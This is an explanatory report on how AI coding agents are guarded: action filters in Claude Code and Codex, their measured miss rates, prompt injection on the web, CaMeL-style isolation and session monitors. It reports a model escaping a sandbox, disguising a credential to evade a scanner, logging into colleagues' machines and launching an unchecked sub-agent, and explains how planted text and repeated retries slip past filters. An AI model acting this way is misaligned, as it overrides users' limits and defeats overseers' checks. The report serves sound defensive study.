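The filter receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. Claude Code withholds the agent's words because an agent with a bad plan may explain it persuasively. For example, it might claim that it owns the branch it is about to delete, or that the user has implicitly agreed. Claude Code also withholds the results of actions, which may include web pages or files with planted instructions. If a page leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the filter does not receive the page but can still detect that the user did not ask for this.

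Anthropic tested the filter with other combinations of inputs. When the filter also received the agent's words and the results of its actions, it did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because a longer text gives the agent's account more influence. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

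The drawback is that the filter cannot check facts that appear only in the results of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the filter can't determine whether the agent found the number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The filter also has to make assumptions about the agent's environment. According to Anthropic's documentation, it assumes a code repository is private unless the repository's address, a message from the user or similar evidence suggests otherwise. If the agent runs a command to find out, the filter does not receive the answer.

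Agents can also hand part of their work to a second agent. The first agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised to the filter. The filter therefore checks the task at the handover, while the user's real messages are still available. When the second agent finishes, the filter reviews all of the second agent's actions and warns the first agent if it finds a problem.

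### Block rules and consent

The filter comes with more than twenty rules in plain English that cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, trusting strangers' code or servers, and getting around review or affecting other people's work. In one example from Anthropic's own log, a check failed before an update to a shared system, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent whose login had failed began searching the computer for other credentials.

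A user can override most of these rules, but only by describing the exact action. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who says "force-push this branch" has authorised overwriting shared history, but one who says "clean up the repo" has not. Companies can also write exceptions. The built-in rule against sending data out is a "hard deny", which neither a user's consent nor a company's exception can override. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

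Even a hard deny works only if the model recognises that the rule covers the action. Anthropic therefore tells companies to use ordinary permission rules for anything that must never happen. A program enforces these rules before the filter runs. Companies also have to describe the servers and storage that the filter may trust. By default, it trusts only the current project and the repositories linked to it, so it blocks uploads to a company's own cloud storage until someone lists that storage.

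### After a block

When the filter blocks an action, Claude Code sends the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer way, not to work around the decision. A false block then usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to answer. If the filter gives no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

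The stop is necessary because each retry gives the agent another chance to get a harmful action past the filter. If the filter missed 17% of attempts independently, an agent that tried up to three versions of the same harmful action would get one through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The true figure is probably lower, because the filter is likely to catch later versions for the same reason it caught the first.

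*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that the filter blocked at least one action in about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the filter is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so false blocks alone could produce this figure even if the filter had stopped nothing harmful.

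### Auto-review in Codex

Codex relies mainly on its sandbox to limit what the agent can do. The agent must request approval for anything the sandbox doesn't allow, such as network access, a file outside the project or a new website in the browser. A separate Codex agent approves or denies these requests in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the limits stay the same. Requests to control an app on the user's desktop still go to the user.

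The reviewer receives more than Anthropic's filter does. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the agent's actions and their results. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is withheld. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. If an agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the reviewer may be able to find out who owns the job. But the extra material also exposes the reviewer to misleading explanations from the agent and to instructions planted in the results. In Anthropic's own comparison, withholding this material worked better, but that finding may not carry over to a different model with different instructions.

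Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions in which the automatic reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests it received. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. According to OpenAI, the reviewer usually reduces interruptions about 200-fold.

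Codex also ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer judges the retry too and may still refuse it if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer with GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting. It approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved by hand, so it wrongly blocked at most 0.9% of them, and fewer if some of the staff's approvals were careless. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.

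In tests with planted instructions, the reviewer caught 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. The rate was 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The reviewer also refused at least one action in 96.1% of a set of difficult harmful sessions. This standard is easier to meet because a session with several actions gives the reviewer several chances.

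None of these figures covers harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks actions. In the snapshot, 92.8% of actions went ahead without review. When Qu and colleagues asked four agents to tidy up a folder, three deleted a vital backup in it. Codex would not have sent such a deletion to its reviewer.

### Why miss rates range from 6% to 81%

Several later tests of auto mode gave very different miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, reports the highest. The table lists results for each test set separately.

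| Test set for auto mode | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's changes | 7% |
| 1,053 planted commands in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions by Anthropic's staff | 17% |
| 142 unauthorised changes in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

Anthropic adds that the filter's 89% success rate in the tester study did not fall in long sessions, and that people refused only six of the 116 commands it let through. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study measured how well the filter recognises danger, which it already did well, and barely tested its weak point, judging consent.

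Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for a two-week pilot. Anthropic received some of the successful attacks and changed the filter in response, mainly by giving it more facts about the project, such as whether a repository was public and whether there was unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

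Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had used to improve the filter, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one misses about 8% of them (half of the 12% the old one missed, plus 2% of the 88% it caught). Most of the improvement therefore seems to extend to unseen attacks. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that 7% should not be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use.

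Ji and colleagues wrote 128 routine operations requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They varied how precisely the request named its target, how many targets it could match and how important the affected system was. Each case included items the user was allowed to change and similar items she was not. For example, an agent asked to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" would find the user's job and another with the same ticket number that it had to leave alone.

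An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unauthorised.

| | Unauthorised changes | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the filter judged | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| File edits that skipped the filter | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

Part of the high miss rate comes from the exemption for edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all changes, authorised or not. Ji and colleagues had simulated the live systems with files in the project's folder, so an agent could delete a stored object by removing it from a list. Agents often did this when they could not find the usual command. In an ordinary project, the gap is nearly irrelevant because editing a local list would not delete anything on a server. It is serious at companies that describe their servers in files and have a program apply every change, because there the same edit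 could delete something on a server.

Ambiguity explains more of the result. The filter blocked 30% of the unauthorised changes it judged and 32% of the authorised ones (22 of 69), so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. The 32% may be somewhat too high, because agents repeated some blocked commands and each attempt counted separately. Still, poor results are to be expected when the right answer depends on who owns a job and the filter cannot read the list of owners. Anthropic had accepted this drawback in return for protection against planted instructions.

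The filter seemed to respond to the size of an action. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised changes when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request could match many, though the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. On important systems, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without any checks and only 32.8% with auto mode.

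Ji and colleagues say that their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately chose cases in which forbidden targets are very close to permitted ones, which seldom happens in real requests. A language model judged which changes were authorised, though a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. They also tested the filter as it was in April, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. Their results are best read as the miss rate for one hard kind of request, in which the user's aim is clear but its limits are unstated.

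### Harm that the command does not reveal

A filter can also fail on a request that is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can delete a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code and its whole history in another.

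To measure the problem, they built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a filter that reads only the request and command cannot tell the two apart. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, a collection of ordinary programming requests that lead to harm if the agent carries them out naively.

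The researchers' comparison includes Qwen3Guard, TS-Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, three guard models trained to classify content or actions as unsafe. CARE is a set of fixed rules that passes doubtful cases to a language model. Caper is the researchers' own system.

| Filter | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
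| Auto mode, with a substitute model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These figures are not the filters' miss rates, because the agent often avoided the harm by itself. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, so its row is better evidence about the design than about the product. Qwen3Guard has a perfect score on the safe twins only because it blocked nothing in either version. With TS-Guard, more of the hidden-harm tasks ended badly than with no filter. Each system ran each task only once, and the agent's own behaviour probably varied between runs.

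Caper does better because it runs the command before judging it. It saves the state of the agent's container, turns off the network, runs the command and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why. In one case, the user asked for a database update, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the update. Tether works similarly but judges the effects by fixed rules instead of a model.

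Observing a command's effects mainly reduced false blocks. When the same model had to predict the effects from the command and the files it mentioned, 3.9% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it was given the observed effects, harm rose to 7.8% and false blocks fell to 1.0%. Caper cannot recall a message once it has left the computer, and a malicious program might detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions until later. Wu and colleagues built the hidden-harm tasks themselves and did not test Caper against attackers who adapt to it.

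Guard models have trouble judging whether an action is permitted, as well as detecting hidden effects. Jing and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard let through nearly everything. They also tested a simple direct review of each request, which judged all four versions of a scenario correctly in 22 of 40 cases. A review that forced the model's answers into a fixed format did so in 34. A filter that judges three of the four versions correctly may look accurate on average but still allow the same forbidden transfer every time.

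### Other companies' models, delay and cost

A company that builds its own agent can buy a model to judge the agent's actions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared 22 "decision models" for this purpose, including ones from Microsoft and OpenAI, along with two of Google's Gemini models. A decision model takes a description of an action and a list of questions, and returns a probability for each question without writing text. Beno works at Agent Approve, which makes a filter for coding agents and needed to choose a model for it.

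The test used 2,643 synthetic actions and rules such as "permanently deletes data". When each rule was a single sentence, Jev 1.14, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, detected 89.3% of rule violations but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Beno then added examples of what each rule did and did not cover. Detection rose to 98.2%, and interruptions fell to 4.8%. False alarms had been frequent partly because the filter checked every action against 23 rules, and a mistake on any one of them could interrupt a harmless action.

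All 23 models that were still available, including Google's and Microsoft's, detected more violations with the examples. False alarms per rule fell for all but two models, one of which was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Microsoft's model raised slightly more false alarms when Beno replaced the command names in the examples with general descriptions.

These detection rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they come from an easier task. The models had to decide whether an action had a dangerous property, such as permanently deleting data, without seeing the user's request. This meant they did not have to judge whether the user had consented to the action, and errors in that judgment cause most of the misses in auto mode. Language models also wrote and labelled the test cases.

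| Filter | Median delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust (fixed rules) | A few milliseconds | No model needed for most checks |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.12 seconds | $0.46 per 1,000 checks |
| OpenAI's decision model | 0.19 seconds | $1.40 per 1,000 checks |
| Caper | 3.2 seconds, plus about 0.5 to run an allowed command | $0.019 per task |

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes the fastest system in the table. It rewrites disguised commands in a plain form before matching them against 170 rules, and it can pass ambiguous cases to a language model. Its verdicts were right in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang wrote and 96.7% of 630 others. Yang had revised the rules after working with the 630, and says that they do not count as a test on unseen cases.

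At Jev's list price, the hypothetical provider with 200 million actions a day would pay $92,000 a day to check them all. If only 7.2% of actions reached the filter, as in the Codex snapshot, it would pay about $6,600. That saving is a practical reason to let harmless kinds of action skip the filter, although Ji and colleagues found that harm can also come through actions that skip it. Anthropic says auto mode's effect on cost and delay may be "small". In August, it stopped charging most subscribers for the computing the filter uses.

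### Auto mode as the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, according to *PSA* (Hall, 2026) on the news site 9to5Mac. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some received a one-time offer to switch. Companies on the Enterprise plan and customers who reach Claude through cloud services still had to turn on auto mode themselves.

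That restriction has since ended. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan. A downloaded project cannot turn auto mode on through its own settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* adds that sessions start in manual mode when auto mode is unavailable, for example because an administrator has turned it off.

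On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, extending it beyond programmers. Anthropic had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen the filter in its other products, but the safety results it published with the change apply only to Claude Code. It is also impossible to tell from the default alone how many people keep auto mode on. Inside OpenAI, Auto-review already accounted by April for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed.

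### Objections and the companies' replies

Neither company claims that its filter guarantees safety. Testers at OpenAI misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. The companies argue that a filter should be judged against what people do without one. Many users turn all checks off, and for them a filter that misses 17% of harmful actions would still stop the rest.

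The reply is weaker for people who read each command carefully. One engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. At the self-driving company Nuro, engineers use ordinary permission rules to block the most dangerous deletions, so blocking them doesn't depend on the filter.

The agent and the filter may also share blind spots, especially if they are similar models from the same company. If the agent misreads "clean up the PR", the filter may misread it in the same way. OpenAI responds that the agent has to finish the task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the filter only has to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic tries to address the problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the filter.

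These measures should reduce errors caused by pressure to finish or by the agent's persuasion. They don't help when the judge lacks information, and neither does using a judge from a different company. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the agent and the judge in auto mode came from different developers, yet hidden harm still got through in most tasks. Beno found something similar with 20 very long actions. Ten models had caught every violation, but each fell to 65.2% when he cut off everything after the first 16 kilobytes.

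The last objection is that the companies that make the filters are involved in testing them. Anthropic paid for the tester study, chose the 52 overeager actions and published the comparison of real sessions that also favours auto mode. OpenAI built most of Auto-review's test cases. Both companies have allowed some outside scrutiny. Apollo kept part of its attacks secret from Anthropic, and OpenAI publishes Auto-review's code and policy, so anyone can test it. In a commissioned test, no planted instruction got past auto mode. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, responded by asking for more independent confirmation.

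The independent results so far neither confirm nor refute the companies' figures. Claude Code's filter missed 8.4% of Sistla and colleagues' attacks, close to Apollo's 7%, but Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of 81% on ambiguous requests. Both results can be accurate because an attack usually looks wrong by itself, whereas cancelling a colleague's job looks exactly like cancelling one's own.

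## Prompt injection against many agents at once

Attackers using prompt injection can try as often as they like, because they only need a place to put text that agents will read, not access to anyone's computer. A filter that stops nine in ten attacks is good protection against a single attempt, but an attacker who keeps trying will probably get through.

### How planted text redirects an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a bakery's opening hours. As a joke, the bakery's owner has added a line to the website asking any AI that reads it to answer in rhyme. When the agent opens the page, its model receives that line along with the opening hours. If the model treats the line as an instruction, it gives the user the opening hours in rhyme.

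Prompt injection can work because the user's request and the web page both reach the model as text. The program running the agent can label the page as outside material, but the label is also text, and the model has to learn to follow it. An agent that can only answer questions will at worst give a bad answer, but one that can also send email or run commands may do something harmful.

Users can't avoid the problem by connecting their agents only to services they trust, because those services also deliver text that strangers wrote. In Anthropic's example, a connector to the code-sharing site GitHub may pass every security check and still load a project description that contains hostile instructions.

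### One text, many readers

An attacker writes the injected text once, and every agent that opens the page reads it, so each additional attempt takes almost no extra effort. If 200,000 agents open the page and the text redirects 0.1% of them, the attacker controls 200 agents.

A single planted text may succeed much more or less often than average, because agents that use the same model share its flaws. Using one text against many agents also helps defenders, because once a provider has found the text, it can look for copies in everything its agents read. Attackers can reword the text, but they have to keep doing so.

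Some planted text can affect an agent more than once. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly keep notes and other files from one session to the next. If a planted instruction gets into one of those files, the agent reads it again every time it starts.

### Repeated attempts

Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

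1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Rounding could explain the gap. If the true rate for one attempt were 0.06%, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 5.8% of the time. Or some targets may be much easier than others. Suppose an attack never works on 93 out of 100 targets and works once in 70 attempts on the other seven. The average success rate is again 0.1% per attempt, but the average chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on the same target is only 5.3%, because most of the attempts go to targets on which the attack never works. For each of the seven weak targets, that chance is 76%.

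Results for an older model show that some targets are harder to attack than others. According to The Decoder, very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100, and rounding cannot explain a difference that large.

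Anthropic now uses a newer benchmark, which it developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, and replaced the older benchmark because Claude models had come close to a perfect score. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these results:

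| Model | Attack success on one attempt | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

These figures are not comparable with those for Opus 4.7, because the attacks are different. Anthropic also helped build the test on which its models did best. But the differences between companies are large, and so is the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

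Attacks succeeded less often in OpenAI's own tests of its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol did worst of the three in these tests but best on the newer benchmark, so the ranking of even one company's models depends on which attacks are used. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

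### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Google published a study that looked for planted instructions on the public web. The researchers used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots, each containing two to three billion pages. They first searched for common phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place, and finally checked the results by hand.

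Most of the instructions Google found were fairly harmless. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as invisible text meant to change an AI's tone. Others wanted to improve AI summaries of their pages, promote their businesses or keep AI systems away. A small number of instructions aimed to steal data, and several sites contained instructions for agents to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google considered the deletion attempt it examined unlikely to succeed, and thought that most such instructions were experiments or pranks by individuals. It found few signs of the advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

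The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the underlying counts, so the absolute increase could be small. The search also left out most social media and could miss unusual wording. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found few planted instructions. It examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions followed a few recurring templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, the models followed the instructions in at most 8% of cases. Smaller models that received the page as plain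 text followed them most often. Keeping the page's structure reduced compliance.

Neither search covers private email or shared documents, where an attacker can target a particular company. One page in 100,000 is also a poor guide to how often agents encounter planted text, since agents don't choose pages at random and many of them could read the same popular page.

### Training, scanning and checking actions

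Providers train models to give less authority to instructions in outside material than to the user's. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The improvement over Opus 4.8 suggests that models can still become much more resistant. But training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions without ruling it out, and OpenAI acknowledged last December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

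A scanner can check material for planted instructions before the model receives it. Anthropic recommends scanning the results of online tools as strictly as web pages, even if the tool itself is trustworthy. The scanner can be a small, fast model, though it still adds some delay.

False alarms are a serious problem for scanners. In Google's search, most passages that matched common phrases came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. If one page in 100,000 contains planted instructions and a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary pages, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. A scanner that removed suspicious text would therefore damage a lot of legitimate material. The scanner in Anthropic's auto mode only adds a warning, so a false alarm does little harm, but the agent can still follow a planted instruction.

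If planted text misleads an agent, auto mode's action filter, which never receives the page, may still stop the resulting action. But the filter can only stop harm that involves an action. If a user asks which of three hotels to book and planted text leads the agent to praise the worst one, there is no suspicious action to block. Businesses that plant text to promote themselves want this kind of result.

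Safeguards around the model can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic tested browser agents with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. It reports that 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded with the model alone, 7.6% with an early set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The early safeguards added little protection, so a provider cannot assume that a second layer will help much.

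### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code and Codex on 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
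| The latest Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic. It had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison, so no model compared faced attacks designed specifically for it. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one.

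The newer Claude models resisted these attacks very well, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. With permission checks off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts, which left the filter and scanner almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. This was a weaker result than in OpenAI's own injection tests, where it caught more than 90% of attempts.

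The comparison may be unfair to both products as people use them, because Trajectory Labs connected the agents to a browser with its own software and so did not test the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, where such safeguards might have helped. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published its findings, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results.

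With no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% (the 95% upper limit), if the attempts were independent. But each scenario was run ten times, and those runs were not separate attacks. If each scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the upper limit would be about 4%. Even at 0.4%, a text that reached a million agents would redirect 4,000 of them. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker who adapted the text to auto mode might do better.

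### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A different approach is to assume that some planted text will fool a model and to prevent that model from choosing actions. In the basic design, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans the work without ever reading outside material, and a second model reads that material but cannot use tools. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into a system called CaMeL in 2025.

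Suppose a user asks an agent to send Priya a summary of some meeting notes. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program:

1. notes = read(meeting notes)
2. summary = summarise(notes)
3. send(summary, Priya)

An ordinary program then carries out the steps. In the second step, it gives the notes to the reading model, which returns a summary. An instruction planted in the notes may make the summary wrong, but it cannot add a fourth step that sends the notes to a stranger, because the planning model finished its program without seeing the notes.

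An attacker might still change the information that a legitimate step uses. If the plan took Priya's address from the notes, for example, planted text could supply a different address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL therefore records where every piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks these records and allows or refuses the action. CaMeLoT extends this design with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events.

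*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on a standard benchmark with "comparable task performance". Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of task performance in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which studied groups of agents where one agent delegates work to others. They measured how many of 112 harmless industrial maintenance tasks each group completed. Multi-CaMeL is their extension of CaMeL.

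| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a result showed that the task needed another step, an ordinary agent could add one, but a CaMeL agent could not. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to lose less, but the evidence is mixed, since Fable 5 lost 21 percentage points with ordinary CaMeL and GPT-4.1 lost only 17. The researchers also turned off CaMeL's data-checking policies, which would probably block some harmless tasks too.

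If one agent includes outside text in its instructions to another, the second agent treats that text as a request from its user. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and outside data separately, so the second agent's planner never receives the data. In a test with 949 attacks per model, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL.

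For GPT-5.5, however, no attack in this test succeeded even without CaMeL, so the protection had no measurable benefit. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 73.2% with CaMeL and to 66.0% with Multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded. CaMeL is meant to protect even against attacks nobody has thought of, but this requires the software to track data correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that the current version can lose track of some outside influences.

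Agents that use a screen are harder to protect in this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the planner wrote a program with a branch for each situation it could predict, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for simpler tasks without a screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the figure for the same tasks was 28.4%.

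The plan also doesn't fully protect these agents. An attacker cannot add a new action, but misleading content on the screen can send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks because a click has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw. Both attacks they developed could still get past these checks.

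Coding agents also have difficulty planning in advance. An agent repairing a program usually has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next, and an attacker may have written part of what it reads.

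## Monitoring whole sessions

An agent that chooses its steps as it goes can cause harm through steps that would each have been allowed on their own. Suppose a company lets its agent pay bills but requires a manager's signature on any payment above £5,000. A user asks the agent to pay a £12,000 bill today, while the manager is on holiday. The agent sends the supplier three payments of £4,000. Each payment is under the limit and goes toward a genuine bill, but together they avoid the required signature.

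An action filter decides whether a single action may run, while a session monitor reviews a series of actions and judges what they are leading to. Both may read the same material, since auto mode's filter also receives the agent's earlier actions. But if an agent makes three payments that the rules allow individually, the filter has to judge each one as it comes, while a monitor can flag them as a group. The monitor can also take longer, because the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

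### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built such a monitor after trouble with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when a limited group of employees used the model, it often kept looking for a way out of a sandbox that blocked it, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user.

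In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour finding a flaw in it and then published the work.

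In another session, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and continued. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. Anyone reading the session would have understood what was happening, but the scanner only checked for credentials.

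OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. Its models had been getting worse at remembering their instructions as sessions went on, so it trained the model to remember them over long sessions. It also made it easier for users to see what the agent had done and added a monitor that reads the whole session so far. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a security boundary or a limit the user set, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

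To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- The agent started a second agent with its checks turned off, though it could have done the job with them on.
- While looking for a missing resource, it logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to log in to some that belonged to colleagues.
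- When its commands kept hanging, it issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran.

The last miss seems to have been minor partly by luck. OpenAI gives no counts, so nobody outside the company can calculate a miss rate. The model also did not always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replays. The company has since restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. That is encouraging, but a few weeks of limited use cannot rule out rare failures.

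### Before, during or after

OpenAI quickly withdrew the speedrun submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries cited it. Reviewing an agent's actions afterward cannot undo a disclosure like this.

| When the check happens | Delay for the user | Computing cost | Damage already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Every checked action waits | One or more checks per action | None, if the filter blocks the action |
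| During the session | None until an alert pauses the work | Repeated reading of a growing record | Whatever happened before the alert |
| After the event | None | One reading of the record | All of it |
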